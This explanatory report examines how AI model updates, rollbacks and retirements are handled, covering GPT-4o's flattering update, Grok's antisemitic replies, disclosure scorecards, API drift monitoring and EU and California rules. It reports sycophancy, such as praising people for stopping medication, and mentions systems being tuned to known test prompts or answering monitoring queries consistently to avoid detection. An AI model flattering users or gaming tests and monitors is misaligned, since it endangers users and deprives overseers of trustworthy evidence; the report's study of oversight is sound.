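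Old answers can also influence the restored model. A rollback restores the earlier weights, and perhaps the earlier prompt, but if a user continues a conversation from while the faulty update was live, the flattering answers are still in the model's input. Starting a new conversation removes most of this influence, unless the memory feature carries some of it over.

Public posts are harder still to undo. X deleted some of Grok's antisemitic replies, but copies of them and jokes about them stayed on the web. Users can also copy a private chatbot's behaviour. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that before OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, some users were training their own imitations of it on answers they got through the API. These imitations are probably poor, but OpenAI cannot withdraw them.

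Trust also returns slowly, if at all. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found fewer complaints after GPT-5.1 but little new enthusiasm. OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying users within days, but the campaigners were still active more than a year later. By then they had a second grievance, because OpenAI had withdrawn the model again.

### Whether users should be able to keep an old version

Rahimzadeh and colleagues recommend that, where possible, companies keep established models available during a transition. Businesses already have similar options. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* lets organisations switch on some older models for a limited period, and developers can sometimes pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

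But every extra model costs money. Its weights occupy expensive processors (GPUs) even if few people use it, and the company has to test each new filter or feature with it. When GPT-4o came back in August 2025, Altman limited another old model, GPT-4.5, to the most expensive individual plan because "it costs a lot of GPUs".

Safety is the stronger objection. The audit *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 14 conversations each in the ChatGPT app, with another AI model playing a user who was drifting into delusion or conspiracy theories. After adjusting for severity, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per reply as GPT-5. GPT-4o also suggested outside help less often as the conversation went on, while GPT-5 suggested it more often. This was a small test with a simulated user, but the difference is large.

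The people most attached to GPT-4o may also be those it could harm most, which is a reason to retire it and also a reason not to do so overnight. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, called the problem ethically complicated because a chatbot should be more careful with life advice, but someone who already relies on it could be hurt if that support disappears without warning. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users would lose a support system, though healthy people might be fine.

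Bringing a model back can also have downsides. A post on OpenAI's forum, *[Paper] What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, summarises an MIT Media Lab study of five online communities for users of AI companions. The researchers found that distress depended less on the technical change than on how people interpreted it. When a loss seemed reversible, some got stuck trying to recreate the old personality. GPT-4o's return in August 2025, with no end date, may have encouraged users to hope that such losses could be reversed.

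For an ordinary replacement, the company should probably keep both versions available for a period, with an end date that it announces at the start and sticks to. Several months would be reasonable, since developers normally get at least six. But a version with a dangerous fault, such as the overly flattering GPT-4o of late April 2025, should not stay available just because some users enjoy its praise.

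Some #Keep4o supporters want a permanent solution. In October 2026 one of them, BlueBeba, proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of GPT-4o as an archive, without its training data or methods. This would spare OpenAI the cost of running the model, and people could use it for as long as they liked. But they could also run it without ChatGPT's filters, and OpenAI could never recall it if the harm turned out to be worse than expected. If OpenAI keeps the weights in storage instead, it can still publish them later or let researchers study the model under supervision, but the people who miss GPT-4o would have to keep waiting.

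## Who can see an update, and what the rules require

Users can object to a change, or ask for the old version back, only if they know the model has changed. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, the new name appeared on everyone's screen. But developers make many changes without renaming the model, and then neither users nor regulators can reliably tell that it has changed.

Updates are a particular problem for safety testing because each test covers only one version of a model. AI companies publish their test results, and customers, researchers and regulators treat them as evidence about the product. If a company later retrains the model, edits the system prompt or loosens a filter, the published results still describe the old version, and the new one may behave differently.

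### Safety reports and the versions people use

In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard of how well companies document such changes. It covers nine providers that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, such as Amazon's Bedrock, that run other companies' models. The 29 questions for providers include whether a customer can fix an exact version, whether a public log records changes in behaviour, and whether a safety report identifies the version tested. The scorecard counted only evidence that an outsider could check, such as public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access.

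The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. Two questions about consumer chatbots did not apply to Cohere, so its 22 points were a slightly larger share of its possible total than OpenAI's 23.

| What the company makes public | Providers |
|---|---|
| Safety test results in figures | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 of 9 |
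| A documented way to fix an exact version | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots its aliases point to | 2 of 9 |
| The exact version that its safety report covers | 1 of 9 (Anthropic, in part) |
| A way to link an answer from the API to the version tested | 0 of 9 |
| The dated snapshot running in its chatbot | 0 of 7 |

Most of these companies test their models and publish results, but an outsider can't confirm that the results apply to the model now in use. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives scores for "gpt-5-main", the name of a product line. Developers can request a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, which may well be the model OpenAI tested, but the report doesn't say.

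Anthropic came closest, stating in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that the evaluations ran on the final released snapshot, though some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Even with a named snapshot, customers have only the provider's word that the weights, prompt and filters behind that name are the ones it tested.

Better labels are technically possible. Replicate, one of the hosts, identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code computed from the files, so different files get different codes. A researcher who writes down the hash can ask for the same files months later, but still has to trust Replicate to run them.

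One person assigned all the scores. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each one but did not score the companies separately, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. There are also small errors, such as giving the number of providers that document changes in behaviour as both four and three. These problems make the ranking less reliable than the zeros in the table. A single counterexample would refute a zero, and Abraham and Bucknall found only near misses when they searched current and archived documents for one. They also stress that a low score reflects what a company discloses. A company that tested every change carefully but published nothing would still score low.

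Outsiders who run their own tests may also be breaking a contract. Six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking (testing models to compare them) or have terms against competing uses that are broad enough to discourage it. Cohere, which is near the top of the scorecard, explicitly bans benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall want the law to protect people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or regulation.

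### Three triggers for disclosure

Rules on AI often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without explaining what counts. Abraham and Bucknall propose three more specific triggers, each with its own consequence:

- If a change shifts scores on a set of capability tests beyond a threshold, markedly alters what the model refuses, or adds a dangerous capability, the company repeats its full safety evaluation.
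- If the model's answers to a large fixed set of prompts drift beyond a threshold, the company updates its documentation.
- If the company changes a part around the model, such as the system prompt, a filter, routing or the computing time for each answer, it records the change in a log within a fixed period.

The third trigger would have covered xAI's deliberate edits to Grok's political instructions in July 2025, which xAI published anyway. It would have done little about the retired instructions that returned on 7 July, because nobody at xAI knew that the prompt had changed. Regular drift tests on the live bot might have revealed the change.

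HH, the flattering GPT-4o of April 2025, would also have needed a drift test, but the test would have worked only if its prompts tempted the model to flatter. Abraham and Bucknall do not specify the thresholds. They warn that companies may tune their models to a known set of prompts while behaviour drifts on other prompts, and suggest rotating the prompts or letting approved outsiders use secret ones.

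### How outsiders can detect a change

Outsiders can sometimes detect a change that a company has not disclosed. A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few probabilities along with the answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these numbers in four steps:

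1. They send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens.
2. They repeat this many times. The numbers fluctuate even when nobody has changed anything, because servers process requests in groups and different machines give slightly different results.
3. They average each token's log probability over an earlier and a later period and compute the mean gap, S = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n, where a and b are the two averages for each of n tokens.
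4. They mix all the replies together, split them at random into two groups, and compute S again. After many such splits, they count how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one. If it rarely does, something has probably changed.

Suppose three tokens have averages of −0.2, −2.0 and −4.0 in the first period and −0.9, −1.1 and −3.5 in the second. The gaps are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5, so S is 0.7.

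A single letter is enough because retraining usually changes weights throughout the model, which slightly shifts even unrelated answers. Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models and found that the method could detect a single step of extra training. Checking a model every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a method that repeats a set of algebra questions. The cheaper method was at least as accurate, scoring 0.915 against 0.878 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, though the margins of error overlap.

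The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. They could not confirm these because xAI and Fireworks did not reply to their questions, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The researchers deliberately used a strict test for flagging changes, so they probably missed smaller ones.

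The 34 out of 37 figure partly reflects the researchers' choice of endpoints, most of which served open models. Dividing the number of changes by the monitoring time corrects for this. If OpenAI, xAI and Azure count as the providers of closed models, their endpoints had 3 changes in 11.3 years of combined monitoring, or 0.27 a year. The others had 34 in 31.5 years, or 1.08 a year. Three changes are too few for a precise comparison, but the difference is notable because people may expect a model with public weights to stay the same. A host can compress the weights or change the software that runs them without changing the model's name. OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, showed no changes.

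The method can't monitor most consumer chatbots, because their apps show only text. Even on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned the probabilities. Checking OpenAI's API wouldn't reveal an edit to ChatGPT's system prompt either, because the API doesn't use that prompt. Outsiders can compare the wording of a chatbot's answers instead, but the version Chauvin and colleagues tested scored only 0.67 on their small changes.

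Providers can also make monitoring harder. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which raises the cost of each check. A provider could also recognise the monitoring queries and give them consistent replies, though it would risk its reputation if anyone found out.

People can't tell from an alarm whether the provider has retrained the model or replaced a server, or whether the change is harmful. With HH, they would have learned little from an alarm beyond what Altman had already announced on X. The method is most useful for changes that nobody announces, which researchers can then investigate with slower and more expensive tests.

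### How businesses can test a version before using it

A business that builds on another company's model can protect itself better than someone using an app. It can specify a dated snapshot of the model and test each newer version before switching. Repeating the same tests on each version to see whether anything that used to work has stopped working is called regression testing.

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) divide the testing of a new model version into three parts. A "production contract" states in measurable terms what the model must do. The business groups its tests by the kind of risk they cover, and a "compatibility gate" blocks a new version that fails any group. For a programming assistant, the gate might require that more than 95% of database code passes its tests, that all output in JSON (a strict format that other programs read) is valid, and that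 no code has a security fault.

Scoring the groups separately matters because the average can rise even when one group's score falls. Suppose a new version raises the score for database code from 96% to 100% but lowers the score for valid JSON from 100% to 97%. The average rises from 98% to 98.5%, but three in every hundred JSON files would now fail in the program that reads them.

Chishti and colleagues tried the idea by hand on seven Claude models, running each of 25 prompts three to five times. The models were fairly consistent on login and database code but less so on formatted output, and one wrote JavaScript instead of Python. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they took as a hint of an unannounced change. Chance explains this at least as well, since they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another.

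They also cite a well-known earlier result as an example of change without a new version: the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. But Chauvin and colleagues point out that this result came from an explicit comparison of different versions. It is better evidence that a new version can break a customer's product than that OpenAI silently changed an existing one.

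Random variation also makes it hard to set a gate's threshold. With 100 tests and a required pass rate above 95%, a model with a true pass rate of 97% would fail the gate about 18% of the time. A model with a true rate of only 93% would wrongly get through about 16% of the time. Running a thousand tests would make both errors rare, but would take ten times as long. A rule of "no security faults" also needs many tests, because even after 100 clean results, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 3%.

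A gate can block an update only if the business decides when to switch. With an alias, the provider may already have changed the model by the time a test fails, and the business then needs an older snapshot to return to. Even with a snapshot, the gate can only delay the update until the provider retires the old version. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classifies a provider's silent updates separately from faults in how a business connects the model to its own software.

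### Whether companies should publish their system prompts

System prompts are the easiest part of a chatbot to disclose, because they are already written in ordinary language. Neumann and colleagues asked 109 users what they wanted to know about them:

| Users' view | Share |
|---|---|
| Want some transparency | 89% |
| Want the full text | 27% |
| Prefer a summary | 23% |
| Want information when they first use the system | 60% |
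| Want information when the system is updated | 55% |
| See security risks in publishing prompts as a valid concern | 73% |
| See misuse as a valid concern | 57% |

Most people in the survey wanted openness even though they took its risks seriously. The sample was small, so the figure for the full text could easily be off by eight percentage points. The sample also leaned towards frequent users, with 44% using AI at least daily. Saying in a survey that you want information takes little effort, so many of these people might never read a prompt even if they could.

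The main argument for secrecy is that a published prompt can help people get round a chatbot's safety rules or help competitors copy the company's work. But secrecy often fails. For the same study, Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 prompts, all but 32 from public GitHub collections, which included many that users had extracted from chatbots. Outsiders also obtained GPT-4o's prompts in April 2025. Secrecy therefore offers limited protection from determined attackers and leaves most users uninformed.

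Publishing the prompt can help even if few people read it, because a few experts can alert everyone else. But the published prompt has to match the one in use, as Grok's July fault showed. The best arrangement is probably for software to publish the prompt directly from the running system, with dates and a short summary of each change. A company could withhold lines that would help attackers, as long as it marked the omissions.

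### What California and the EU require after a change

OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments to test and announce their changes have so far been mostly voluntary. Three sets of rules now impose or describe duties that may apply after a change, but none clearly covers both kinds of fault. The table assumes each rule was already in force.

| Rule | Prompt edit like Grok's | Retraining like GPT-4o's |
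|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Very probably not caught | Perhaps a report, but none on flattery |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Probably not caught in advance | Updated documentation, and perhaps a new risk assessment |
| EU Digital Services Act | Caught only through a wider assessment of Grok on X | Caught only if the change counts as a major new function or falls within a yearly assessment |

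A company can give advance notice of a change only if it knows about it, so even with a duty to report, xAI would not have done so for the unauthorised edit to Grok in May 2025 or the accidental one in July.

SB 53 applies to "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the National Law Review. Its main duties are in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The section doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to publish a safety framework that describes how they decide whether a model has been substantially modified.

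This lets the companies set much of their own threshold for reporting, so a company that wants to avoid reports has a reason to set it high. The rules still constrain a large developer, which must follow its framework and must not make materially false statements about doing so.

The content of the report is a bigger obstacle. It must give facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. A model that praises people for stopping their medication endangers some of them, but those assessments aren't meant to cover that kind of danger. So even if OpenAI had treated HH as a substantial modification, the report could have met the law's requirements without mentioning flattery. It is also unclear whether the law would have applied to GPT-4o, because OpenAI has not published how much computing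 went into training it. A prompt edit doesn't change the model's weights, so the rule very probably wouldn't cover it unless xAI's own framework included it.

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), those rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The faults in GPT-4o and Grok occurred before both dates. Under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, companies that sign commit to keeping their model documentation up to date. A retraining like HH would presumably affect that documentation.

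The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* goes further for the most advanced models. Signatories commit to a full assessment of systemic risks before release and again under the conditions in Measure 7.6 of the code. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code* places this repeat assessment before updates to the Model Report, the company's formal account of the model. Between full assessments, signatories monitor the model in use and run lighter tests at points they choose, such as after a certain time or amount of training.

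A retraining like GPT-4o's could therefore lead to a new assessment, but only if it met the conditions, and the assessment would cover systemic risks, not every fault in the model's behavior. The most useful requirement for a fault like HH may be one that GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* describes, under which signatories must state in the Model Report how they intend the model to behave. OpenAI had already written in its specification that its models should not be sycophantic, so a regulator would at least have a written standard to compare HH with.

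The chapter covers providers of AI models, not AI systems, which are the finished products built around models. When companies assess a model's risks, they should still consider the surrounding software as far as they can foresee it. An assessment could therefore include a Grok-style prompt, but editing the prompt would probably not trigger a new assessment. A serious incident after the edit could lead to a wider assessment, but the public would already have seen the model's replies by then.

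### The Digital Services Act and Grok

The Digital Services Act applies to very large online platforms and search engines, so it can cover a chatbot's prompt and filters as well as its model. Platforms must regularly assess the risks of their services. They must also do so before introducing functions that significantly affect those risks, according to CADE's *Commission expands DSA investigation into X to cover Grok integration*.

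The European Commission has begun to test this duty on Grok but has not yet enforced it. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (26 January 2026) announced an investigation into whether X had properly assessed Grok's functions and had sent the Commission the extra assessment before launching functions with a "critical impact". The announcement concerns illegal content such as manipulated sexual images, some possibly of children, and does not mention the antisemitic replies of July 2025. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* notes that opening a case does not prejudge its outcome, and the Commission had still not reached a decision on 3 December 2026.

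None of the three annual risk reports X has published assesses Grok, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. She argues that X should have included Grok because their legal and technical links make it either part of X or a related system. Her argument is strong for the reply bot, which works only through posts on X. The Commission may still define the boundary between X and Grok differently.

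Even if the Commission agrees with her, one edited sentence in a prompt is unlikely to count as a new function. The reply bot itself is more likely to count as one. A proper assessment of the bot could have examined who could change its instructions and what would happen if it copied the tone of a hostile post. The Act could therefore have made the July fault less likely, although it would not have required xAI to report the code update that caused it.

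ChatGPT will soon have similar duties. The Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the end of December as the deadline for compliance. The risks the Commission is examining in Grok's case include serious harm to mental well-being, so the Act is better suited to a fault like HH's than SB 53 is, if the designation covers ordinary conversations as well as searches. But a yearly assessment would come too late for most of OpenAI's updates, and the company would have to judge each time whether a change in the model's manner was important enough to need a separate assessment.
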